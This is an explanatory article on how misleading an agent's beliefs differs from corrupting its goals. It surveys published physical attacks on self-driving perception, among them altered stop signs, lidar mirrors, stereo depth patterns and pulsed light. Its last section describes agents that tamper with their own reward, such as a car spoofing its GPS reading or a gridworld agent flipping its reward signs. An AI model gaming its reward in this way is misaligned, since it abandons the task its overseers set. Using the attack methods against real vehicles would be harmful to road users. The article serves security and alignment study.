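# Misleading an agent about the world versus corrupting its goals: what physical attacks on driving systems show

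## What is the difference between misleading an agent and changing its goal?

An artificial agent, such as a chess program or the software that drives a robotaxi, takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that serve a goal. Someone can cause an agent to do harm by corrupting either its information about the world or the goal it pursues. A self-driving car that runs a stop sign may have failed to detect the sign, or it may have detected the sign but given it too little weight, and an onlooker could not tell which.

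An agent takes in *evidence* about the state of the world through its sensors or other inputs, and uses it to form *beliefs*, which are its internal estimates of that state. Its *objective*, or goal, is what its choices aim at, given those beliefs. *Evidence manipulation* changes the agent's surroundings or sensor input so that it forms false beliefs. The result is a *misled agent*, which still pursues its original objective but acts on false beliefs. *Goal corruption* changes the objective itself, through the agent's reward, training, weights (the numbers that a neural network learns) or the instructions it accepts. The result is a *redirected agent*, which pursues a different objective from the one people gave it.

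### The agent loop

The standard mathematical description of an agent that cannot see everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with a robot navigating an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors confuse one kind of corridor junction with another, so it never knows for certain where it is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The process has six parts.

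| Part | Symbol | Meaning | For a car nearing a junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | S | the ways the world might be | a stop sign is there, or it is not |
| Actions | A | what the agent can do | stop, or drive on |
| Transitions | T | how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action | where the car and the traffic end up after it brakes |
| Rewards | R | how good each action is in each state | a heavy penalty for driving past a sign, a light one for stopping |
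| Observations | Ω | what the agent can sense | the detector reports a sign, or reports none |
| Observation function | O | how likely each observation is, given the action and the state it leads to | how often the detector reports a sign that is there |

In each cycle, the agent receives an observation of the world, revises its belief, and chooses an action that helps to bring about the world's next state. Kaelbling and her colleagues divide the agent into a state estimator, which combines the previous belief, the last action and the new observation into a new belief, and a policy, which maps that belief to an action.

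The belief assigns a probability to every possible state, because an agent with only a single best guess cannot tell when it is lost and should look around first. In their smallest example, a robot is somewhere in a row of four squares, and the goal is the third. At the start, each of the other three squares has a probability of one third. The robot tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. The probability of the first square then drops to 0.10, and those of the second and fourth rise to 0.45 each. After the robot tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 0.74.

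Bayes' rule produces these figures. The new belief in a state s′, after action a and observation o, is proportional to

O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where b is the old belief and the sum runs over all the states s that the world might have been in. The sum gives the chance that the world has arrived in s′, and the first factor gives the chance that s′ would produce what the agent has just observed. Suppose a car starts with even odds on a stop sign at the next junction. Its detector reports a sign in 98 of 100 cases where one is there, and in 2 of 100 where there is none. Signs do not come and go as a car approaches, so the transition term drops out. A report puts the belief at 0.98, and the absence of a report puts it at 0.02.

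The policy depends on the expected reward of each action, which is the action's reward averaged over the possible states, weighted by the agent's belief in each state. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks strange, since the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the state estimator is based on a correct model of observations and transitions, so the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities and the calculated reward is the true expected reward.

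Evidence manipulation breaks that condition. If somebody hides the sign from the detector, a missing report becomes weaker evidence that there is no sign, but the car still calculates with the old probabilities. It does the arithmetic correctly using an observation model that is now wrong.

### Where interference can enter

Surveys of attacks on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, treat nearly every part of this process as a target. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by which part of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) they alter. Under this scheme, tampering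 with an observation counts as a change to the observation function and leaves the reward function unchanged.

Someone who steals a stop sign changes the state of the world, and a car that then believes there is no sign is right. Someone who leaves the sign standing but makes the camera miss it changes the observation, and the same belief is false. Someone who seizes the brakes overrides the action, which may leave the car's belief correct and its objective unchanged. Tampering with the rewards during training, or with the finished policy, can change the objective.

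One branch of the theory studies adversaries that change only what the agent observes, not the transitions or rewards. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defines a process in which an adversary shows the agent a false state in place of the true one. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the action takes effect in the true state. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) uses the same set-up and specifies that, for each true state, the adversary may present only false states from a fixed set.

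Security specialists more often classify attacks by when they happen. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates the training stage, when an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code, from the deployment stage, when the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. The stage of an attack does not determine whether it misleads the system or changes its goal. Poisoned training data can cause a sign detector to misread certain signs, which gives the car false information but leaves its objective intact. During deployment, an instruction that the system wrongly accepts can change its goal without altering the model's weights.

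### Two designs for a driving system

How clearly an engineer can separate a real vehicle's beliefs from its objective depends on how the vehicle was built. The older design is a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the security of driving AI, describes what the AI modules do with that data. Perception extracts objects, lanes and traffic lights; localisation finds the vehicle's own position; prediction estimates where other road users are heading; planning picks a safe trajectory that follows the traffic rules. A control module turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. In terms of the loop, everything before planning is the state estimator. An engineer can identify the logged list of detected objects as the belief and the planner's cost terms as the objective.

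Errors can pass from one module to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. It also notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a label, so a planner has little to check the label against. But a perception error doesn't always affect how the vehicle drives. Shen and colleagues point out that the missed object may be too far away to matter, or that the module which tracks objects over time may tolerate the miss. An attack can therefore have model-level success, where the perception model errs on an image, without system-level success, where the whole vehicle function fails or the vehicle acts wrongly.

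The other design is a single learned model that goes from sensor data to driving. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network, already mapped a camera image and laser range data to a steering direction. As late as 2022, Shen's group wrote that such end-to-end designs served only for demonstrations. That has changed, and current versions add language. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes these models as a = H(F(x)). F is a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together, and H converts its output into waypoints or control commands. The input x includes the camera images, the lidar points, the vehicle's own speed and steering angle, and an instruction in words, such as to turn left at the next intersection. Evidence about the road and the statement of the task therefore enter the model together, and the formula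 does not distinguish beliefs from objectives.

Commercial practice lies between the chain and the single model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a fast encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model handles rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to an open lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. The components exchange learned codes that humans cannot read directly, but they also produce explicit lists of objects and road features.

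According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and the vision-language model provides only "hints" because it is too slow for real-time control. Understanding AI's newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens Waymo's approach to those Tesla and Wayve describe.

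The objective is harder to find in a system like Waymo's than in a classical planner. Waymo trains its driving model partly in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its behavior, and what the model learns from them is stored in its weights. The validation layer also contains part of the objective, as rules that engineers can read.

### Adversarial examples, on screen and on the street

NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The early cases were image files with slightly altered pixels. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) distinguish digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has taken the picture, from physical attacks, which change the object or interfere with the imaging beforehand.

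A *physical adversarial attack* is a deliberate change to objects, markings or light in the real world that makes a machine-learning system err. It is harder to carry out than a digital attack because it has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, and despite the camera's processing. The change also has to be visible to a camera without looking suspicious to people.

*Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues) traces such an attack from start to finish. The attacker changes something in the scene, and the perception system reports the wrong sign, the wrong light colour or an obstacle that does not exist. The planner, which nobody has tampered with, plans from this information, the controls carry out the plan, and an accident may follow.

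Research up to 2021 has the same slant. Of the 53 papers that Shen and colleagues collected, more than 86 per cent dealt with perception, and none studied prediction or planning. The papers' findings are therefore almost entirely about the agent's evidence rather than its goals.

### One junction, three cars

An invented example illustrates the difference. A car approaches a junction and can stop or drive on. The reward for driving on is −100 if a stop sign is there and 0 if it is not. The reward for stopping is −5 either way. The detector has reported a sign, so the car believes with probability 0.98 that one is there. The expected reward for driving on is therefore 0.98 × (−100) = −98, far below the −5 for stopping, so the car stops.

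Now somebody hides the sign from the detector. No report arrives, so the car's belief falls to 0.02, and driving on has an expected cost of 2. The car drives on because that is the option with the lowest expected cost at that belief. It has been misled, but its costs are still the ones its designers set.

The redirected car has an undisturbed view of the sign and, like the first car, assigns a probability of 0.98 to its being a stop sign. But somebody has cut the car's penalty for running a stop sign from 100 to 4. The expected penalty for driving on is now 0.98 × 4 = 3.92, which is less than the penalty of 5 for stopping, so this car drives on too.

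If both cars learn the truth, each is certain that the sign is there. The misled car now compares an expected cost of 100 for driving on with a cost of 5 for stopping, so it stops. The redirected car compares 4 with 5 and keeps going. No belief would make it stop, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and its expected cost of driving on therefore cannot exceed 4. The misled car, which still has the original costs, stops whenever it gives the sign a probability above 0.05.

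Independent evidence can help a misled car, but not one whose goal has been changed. Waymo treats its detailed maps as a "prior", an expectation set before any sensor data arrives. Suppose the invented car has a map that puts the probability of a sign at this junction at 0.99, and the sign is again hidden from its detector. Bayes' rule now gives a probability of about 0.67 that the sign is there. The expected loss from driving on is 67, so the car stops even though it never detected the sign. The redirected car will drive on even with the same map.

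A real case may involve both changes at once. Suppose the car's belief falls from 0.98 to 0.15 and its penalty from 100 to 20. The expected penalty is then 3, and the car drives on. Restoring either value would make it stop, since 0.15 × 100 is 15 and 0.98 × 20 is 19.6. Because the choice depends on the product of belief and penalty, someone who sees only the choice may be unable to tell which of them has changed. *Misalignment*, loosely the gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it, easily describes a car whose goal has been changed, but whether it also describes a misled car depends on the definition.

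### How well the vocabulary fits

Describing a car as having beliefs and objectives is a way of modelling it and doesn't imply that it has an inner life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett and defines an intentional agent as anything that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) applies the same test of usefulness to descriptions of AI systems.

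Describing a system as an agent is more useful for some systems than for others. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) recounts an old disagreement over thermostats and guided torpedoes, which some writers count as agents, while others hold that a thermostat only behaves in some ways as if it were one. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system both as a device, meaning a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and as an agent, meaning something that optimises a function. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. They test this on objects moving in a toy grid world, which is very different from traffic, but the idea that systems can fit the description of an agent to different degrees still applies.

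The terms "belief" and "goal" apply almost literally to a modular car with a list of detected objects and a planner that minimises a written cost function. The three invented cars are all modular, which is part of why they are so easy to tell apart. ALVINN is closer to a device, with only a few dozen units between image and steering. Describing what it believed about the road adds little to describing which images produced which turns.

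This distinction is hard to apply to vision-language models, which take instructions and in some cases give reasons in words, but keep no separate record of beliefs and objectives. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) think that attributing beliefs and goals to language models is difficult at best and possibly underdetermined, meaning that the facts about a model may not settle which ones it has. The same is probably true of a driving system built on such a model. But even if there is no fact about what the system believed, there is still an answer to whether it would have stopped if its input had been accurate.

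## What have physical attacks on driving systems shown?

Researchers have made driving systems miss real signs and obstacles, detect ones that are not there, misread signs, misjudge distances and lanes, and lose the use of a sensor. Most of this evidence concerns perception models. Results for whole vehicles are scarcer and more mixed. When one group tried well-known sign attacks on four production cars, most of the attacks had no effect.

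A vehicle's exposure depends partly on its sensors. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, rate the capability an attacker needs as low for cameras and ultrasonic parking sensors, medium for lidar, and medium to high for radar. They list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi. The Waymo therefore has more sensor data that could contradict a false camera image, but this helps only if its software compares the sensors before relying on them. Systems that merge raw data or learned features early can carry one sensor's error into the combined result. Cross-checking is easier when the software interprets each sensor's data separately before combining the results.

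### Real signs and objects that go unseen

A *hiding attack* makes a real object go undetected. In the best-known examples, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues altered the surface of stop signs so that an object detector failed to detect them. ShapeShifter, another 2018 attack, made a widely used detector misidentify stop signs as other objects. These experiments showed that altered physical objects, and not just altered image files, can fool detectors. But they tested only the detectors' output, not whether a vehicle would stop.

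More recent attacks have hidden objects from other sensors. Lidar calculates distance by timing the echo of each laser pulse, assuming that the pulse travelled straight out and straight back. A mirror can make that assumption false. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used a mirror outdoors to hide a traffic cone from a test vehicle's lidar. The sensor correctly timed the vehicle's own pulses, but the mirror had redirected them, so the observation model no longer held.

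### Obstacles that are not there

An *appearing attack* makes the system detect an object that does not exist. Yahia and her colleagues used mirrors to produce this error too, and traced its effects through a complete driving system. Their experimental vehicle ran Autoware, open-source software that handles perception, planning and control. The false lidar points affected all three stages and triggered emergency braking when nothing was in the way.

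Other groups have tried to create phantom vehicles by sending false laser signals to a car's lidar sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and judged that faking an object less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern lidar and robust detectors. This seriously limits the attack, because a car generally brakes hard only for something close.

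Attackers can also create false obstacles without targeting lidar. Gupta and Passerone describe phantom pedestrians and vehicles shown on electronic displays, and printed images on the road surface that camera-based detectors misidentified as objects.

### Misread signs

A system can also detect a sign but misread it. In an experiment that Gupta and Passerone recount, Hsiao and colleagues reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h speed-limit sign, without marking or replacing it, and the classifier read it as 80. This case is harder to classify than a missed cone because a speed limit is also a command, but the immediate error is a misreading of the sign.

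Some misreadings are easier to cause than others. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested several misreadings of German and American signs, first in digital images. Making a stop sign read as a speed-limit sign was the hardest, probably because the two look so different. A single success rate for "sign attacks" can therefore hide large differences in how easy each mistake is to cause, and some mistakes matter far more on the road than others.

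Much of this work still tests only a model's outputs, not how a car behaves. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports attacks that kept some of their effect when the researchers photographed printed signs from different distances and angles. The signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real traffic signs, and the researchers scored the recognition models' answers. This is a harder test than altering an image file, but it doesn't measure how often a car would disobey a sign.

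### Wrong distances and wrong lanes

A system can recognise an object correctly and still be wrong about where it is. Stereo cameras estimate distance by matching points in two images taken from slightly different positions. The larger the shift between matched points, the nearer the object. When the scene contains a repeating pattern, the software may match the wrong points and miscalculate the distance.

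Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Illusion of Depth* (2026). They made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were on one commercial stereo camera. In a real-world driving test, half a second of interference triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. The group found the weakness in two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combined stereo vision with lidar, and two commercial cameras, so it does not come from one badly trained model.

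Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out in the University of Florida's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), that the same error can also occur naturally, without an attacker. A fence, for example, has the kind of regular detail that confuses the matching. The existing defences the team tested were ineffective, so its own defences try to recognise ambiguous matches and stop the software from acting on them.

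The Florida result is notable because earlier depth attacks often worked less well in physical tests than in digital ones. *DepthVanish* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated textures that misled stereo systems in digital tests performed poorly in physical ones, so it introduced a different design. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) also reports physical attacks that caused stereo models to estimate depth incorrectly.

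A second camera does not necessarily correct the first. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers contaminated the cover of one lens of a commercial stereo camera. The depth estimate went wrong even though the other lens had a clean view, because stereo vision needs both images to calculate a distance and cannot measure it independently with each lens.

Attacks also cause large errors in software that people use on the road. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the model in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, on recorded video. When the car in front was within 20 metres, their strongest attack caused an average distance error of 34.45 metres. The model handled random noise much better, with an average error of 0.30 metres. The attack altered video frames digitally, so its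 error rates do not carry over to objects on a street.

The standard case of a misjudged lane is a 2021 simulation by Sato and colleagues. They added markings that looked like dirt to a simulated local road, and an automated lane-centring system lost track of the real lane. The car drifted left and hit an oncoming truck. The system was still steering to keep the car in its lane, but it had misjudged where the lane was.

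### Blinded sensors

Some attacks remove information without putting anything specific in its place. Many cameras merge several exposures so that both bright and dark areas remain visible, which relies on the scene staying much the same between exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes how pulsed light disrupts this process. On a Wyze consumer camera, the pulsed light triggered the built-in response to low visibility in 10 out of 10 trials. Continuous light and randomly timed flashes triggered it in none of 10, so ordinary glare does not explain the result.

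The ten-out-of-ten figure is only for the Wyze camera, which was not controlling a vehicle, so it is not a rate of driving failures. *Hacking traffic cams, DVRs, and autonomous cars with a flashlight* (Laskov, 2026) also lists automotive cameras among the targets and describes the images the attack produces as dark, overly bright or distorted.

Heat can cause several of the errors described above in the thermal cameras that some vehicles use to find pedestrians at night. In *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, Parker (2026) reports on research by the Florida group and partners including Toyota. Heat sources, natural or deliberate, could make a thermal camera lose a pedestrian, show an obstacle that was not there, or keep a ghost image for minutes.

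Whether blinding a sensor causes a false belief depends on how the software handles the missing information, so blinding is less dangerous when the system can detect it. The invented car at the junction starts with a belief of 0.5 that there is a stop sign. If it treats a blinded camera as a working camera that saw nothing, its belief falls to 0.02 and it drives on. If it detects that the camera is blind, the missing report is not evidence either way and its belief stays at 0.5. Driving on then has an expected loss of 50, compared with 5 for stopping, so the car stops.

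### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

The later stages of a driving system can offset a perception error or enlarge it. A review by Zhang, Luo and their colleagues represents these stages as a graph, with conditions on each step from the sensor to the physical result. For example, data from other sensors may override a false reading, while the prediction stage may use a wrong position to forecast a wrong path. The review covers modular systems but not end-to-end models, which may not have these stages as separate parts.

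*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) was the first direct test of how stop-sign attacks affect a whole driving system. The researchers recorded how detectors responded to altered signs in the physical world and fed those responses into a simulated driving system. They tested established attacks at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs. The attacks succeeded against the detectors between 5.2 and 71.2 per cent of the time, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign with any of the attacks or at any of the speeds tested.

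That zero violation rate applied to the attacks available then and did not guarantee safety. When the researchers designed attacks that accounted for the vehicle's motion and the rest of the driving system, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. It ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the attack and the speed. These figures also come from simulation. Together with the earlier zero, they mean that a detector's error rate is a poor guide to violations, since a high error rate may produce none and a moderately higher one may produce many.

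### Four commercial cars

Researchers can inspect the software in simulated systems, but manufacturers keep theirs closed. Only two earlier studies of such sign attacks, from 2022 and 2024, had tested commercial vehicles, and each covered only one vehicle model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, reports a much broader test.

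The researchers borrowed or rented four recent cars, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States, and called them C1 to C4 to protect the manufacturers. C1 recognised stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised speed limits, and C2 recognised both. The researchers tried three published hiding attacks, from 2018, 2019 and 2022, on each of these five recognition functions. Each attack had two versions built on different publicly available models, which made 30 combinations of function and attack version.

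All of these were transfer attacks, in which someone who cannot see inside a commercial system develops an attack on a public model and hopes it will also work on the commercial one. The group tested each combination three times on the roof of an empty car park, at 5 miles per hour in afternoon sunlight. The cars recognised the clean signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two worked in all three. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 per cent, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfers between academic models.

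Both successes were against the stop-sign function of C2. One came from the 2018 attack, which had a published transfer rate of only 18.9 per cent, and the other from the 2019 attack, which had a rate of 46.1 per cent. The 2022 attack had the highest published rate, at 89.8 per cent, and its inventors had already shown it working on a commercial car, but it failed against every function in the new test. Ranking the three attacks by published transfer rate would therefore not have predicted how they ranked in this test.

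The same car that missed altered stop signs recognised all the altered speed-limit signs, so a weakness in one function did not extend to another. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned detection differently for different signs, but they could not inspect the software.

The "100 per cent" success rate against C2 comes from three successes in three runs. An attack that works only half the time would succeed in all three runs one time in eight, so the true rate may be well below 100 per cent. Three failures are equally weak evidence about any single combination. The 84 failed runs together are stronger evidence that these attacks do not transfer widely, although runs with the same car and sign are not fully independent.

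The group estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems high, because the figure counts all the cars sold by five candidate brands, whereas the test covered one model from each of four brands. The results also concern only whether the car displayed a sign to its driver, not whether it would have stopped.

### Why a single glimpse can be enough

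Wang and colleagues traced much of the gap to what they call *spatial memorization*: the car remembers a detected sign and its position until the sign no longer matters, usually when the car has driven past it. Ordinary object tracking also retains objects between detections, but typically for less than three seconds.

To test for this memory, the researchers parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even after a one-second view and a 60-second wait, while C1 never did.

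Memorising signs makes a car harder to fool with a hiding attack but easier to fool with an appearing attack. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect and memorise a sign, and the result of each is independent of the others. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time must work all ten times, so its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. An appearing attack that works only 10 per cent of the time needs to work just once, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, nearly twice that of the hiding attack.

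In practice, the moments are not independent, because the light, the viewing angle and the sign change little from one instant to the next. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all ten, the hiding attack would work 90 per cent of the time and the appearing attack 10 per cent. Real cases will usually fall between this and full independence, so the advantage of the appearing attack depends on how much conditions vary during the approach.

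Spatial memory also differs from Bayesian updating. The hypothetical car at the junction reaches a belief of 0.98 in the stop sign after one report. If the next observation shows no sign, and the errors are independent, the belief falls back to 0.5, and after another miss it falls to 0.02. A car with spatial memory keeps the sign regardless. This protects it against somebody who hides a real sign partway through the approach, but makes a brief false sign harder to discard.

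### The results with memory included

Researchers usually measure an attack by its average success rate over many images or video frames, which doesn't show when the attack fails. An attack that always fails in the first half of a car's approach to a sign and always succeeds in the second half averages 50 per cent. If the car has spatial memory, such an attack would never hide a real sign, because the car would remember detecting it earlier, but it would always make a false one appear.

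Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two new metrics. They divide the distance d over which a car can detect a sign into n stretches and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to do so. The estimated success rates are

hiding: SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

appearing: SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)),

where Π means that the terms for all n stretches are multiplied together. The exponent divides the chances equally among the stretches. With five chances and a 50 per cent success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time and an appearing attack 97 per cent.

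The researchers applied the hiding metric to stop-sign attacks on academic models, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorisation times of up to one second. The table compares the results with the usual average over frames. "Known model" means the attacker could use the details of the target model, and "transferred" means the attack was developed on a different model.

| Hiding attack | Effective combinations on commercial cars | Known model: frame average | Known model: with memory | Transferred: frame average | Transferred: with memory |
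|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The 2018 attack's respectable average success rate conceals a decisive weakness at close range. The attack hid the sign from the known model almost every time beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with spatial memory would need to notice the sign only once, and it would have several chances to do so at that range.

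For transferred attacks, the average success rate over all three methods falls from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent when the calculation includes memory. That is much closer to the 6.67 per cent measured on the cars, which supports memory as a major cause of the gap. Memory cannot be the whole cause, because all six attacks on C1 also failed and C1 had no spatial memory. The scoring may be part of the reason, since the test counted a car as successful if it displayed the stop sign before passing it.

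The low testing speed may also have made hiding attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a sign becomes detectable at 50 metres and the car needs one second to memorise it. By the paper's formula, the car has about 22 chances to memorise the sign at 5 miles per hour and fewer than four at 30. A hiding attack that blocks each chance 90 per cent of the time would then succeed in 9 per cent of slow approaches and 68 per cent of fast ones. The 6.67 per cent success rate in the car-park test therefore probably understates the rate in normal traffic.

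The new metrics also reverse a comparison between hiding attacks and appearing attacks. The 2019 study proposed one of each. Against a known model, the hiding attack was about three times as effective as the appearing attack when judged by frame averages. With memory included, the hiding attack succeeded 45.1 per cent of the time and the appearing attack 87.6 per cent. For transferred attacks, the figures were 12.4 and 64.2 per cent. Another design, intended to make false signs work over a wider range of distances, raised the frame average from below 70 per cent to above 80 per cent. It made almost no difference with memory included, because the simpler version already succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time.

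These rates for appearing attacks are calculated, and the group did not test such attacks on its four cars. The rates still make false signs look like the more urgent problem. A defence against them has to work throughout the approach, whereas a defence against hiding only has to let the car see the sign once.

### Would a driver notice?

Many cars with these functions still rely on a person to notice when the automation fails and take over in time. Ideally, that person also understands why it failed. *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) surveyed 100 car owners in the United States to see whether they would notice and understand such failures.

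The participants first rated pictures of a normal and an altered stop sign, and of a clean and a marked road. They could tell the pictures apart and expected both people and AI to handle the altered scenes less well, but on average they still leaned towards thinking the AI would handle them. They were especially confident about the marked road, the kind of scene that had made the simulated car hit a truck.

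Each participant then watched an 11-second video of one simulated attack. Of the 57 who saw the car overshoot the stop sign, 54 wrote that the car or its AI had stopped at the sign. Only three mentioned tampering. When the researchers asked what information a driver would need to take over safely, 25 gave answers suggesting that they saw no reason to take over.

Forty-three people watched the video of the lane attack, which ended in a collision. Twenty-eight of them blamed a fault or confusion in the AI, and 24 mentioned the condition of the road. Several mistook the markings for ice or a wet patch. On average, neither this group nor the viewers of the other video believed that an attack was the cause.

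Participants watched short videos rather than sitting in a moving car, and the researchers note that the size and angle of the stop sign may have made the alteration hard to see. Only one of the two videos showed a crash, so the type of attack was not the only difference between them. Still, the answers suggest that drivers would be poor at diagnosing a manipulated input. Participants who noticed a failure tended to blame the AI or the weather, and most of those who watched the stop-sign video did not notice one.

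### The goal stays the same

In each of these attacks, the researchers changed a sign, a surface, a lens cover, or the light and heat that reached a sensor. They did not measure the systems' objectives before and after, but they left alone everything in which an objective could be stored: the reward, training, weights and instructions.

The behaviour fits that description. In the commercial test, the same five functions recognised every clean sign, including the stop signs that C2 missed when they carried an attack. With clean signs, recognition returned without any repair to the car's software. The boundary is less clear in a model like OpenPilot's, which detects lanes and other vehicles and also plans the controls, but changing a video frame still doesn't change the trained model.

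Several of the attacks work only because the system's goal is intact. The Autoware vehicle braked for a phantom obstacle because its software was built to avoid collisions. A system that no longer had that goal would have driven straight through. The lane-centring system steered into danger while trying to stay in its lane. In both cases, the system pursued its original objective based on a false belief about where the danger was.

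## How can an agent's goals be corrupted?

The physical attacks on driving systems did not change the systems' objectives. But an agent's objective can come to differ from the one its designers intended, even without an attacker.

| Route | What changes | When | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function tampering | the rule that turns a situation into a reward | while the agent is working | the agent |
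| Reward input tampering | the information that this rule receives | while the agent is working | the agent |
| Corrupted reward channel | the reward that the agent observes | while the agent is learning or working | a designer, a faulty sensor, an outsider or the agent |
| Poisoned training | the examples a model learns from | before deployment | a supplier of data or models, or anyone else with access |
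| Goal misgeneralisation | nothing, but the training fits more than one goal | during training, though it shows only in new situations | nobody |

An agent that takes instructions can also accept one from somebody with no authority to give it.

### Agents that can reach their own reward

The designers of a reinforcement-learning agent express its task as a reward and build the agent to be good at collecting it. If the agent can interfere with whatever produces the reward, it may collect it without doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies when an agent would have a reason to interfere. *Reward function tampering* changes either the reward function, which is usually a computer program, or the human feedback that trains it. *Reward input tampering* leaves the reward function unchanged but gives it false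 information about the world.

The paper analyses both with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

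In the paper's hypothetical case, a self-driving car earns its reward when its GPS receiver reports that it has arrived. In a diagram of this setup, one path runs from the car's driving to its position, then to the GPS reading, and then to the reward. If a bug lets the car alter the reading directly, a second path leads to the reward without any driving. The car finds the bug and stops driving. An agent can gain from interfering only if the diagram has a path like the second one, and even then the diagram alone cannot show that it will.

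### Rocks, diamonds and a changeable reward

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. In one version, the agent can change the reward function. It observes

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

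where d and r are each either +1 or −1. Each of the two numbers has its own square on the grid, and stepping on that square flips its sign. Another square represents the user, and a visit there sets both numbers to their intended values, d = +1 and r = −1. At the start they are the wrong way round, so the agent earns reward for rocks.

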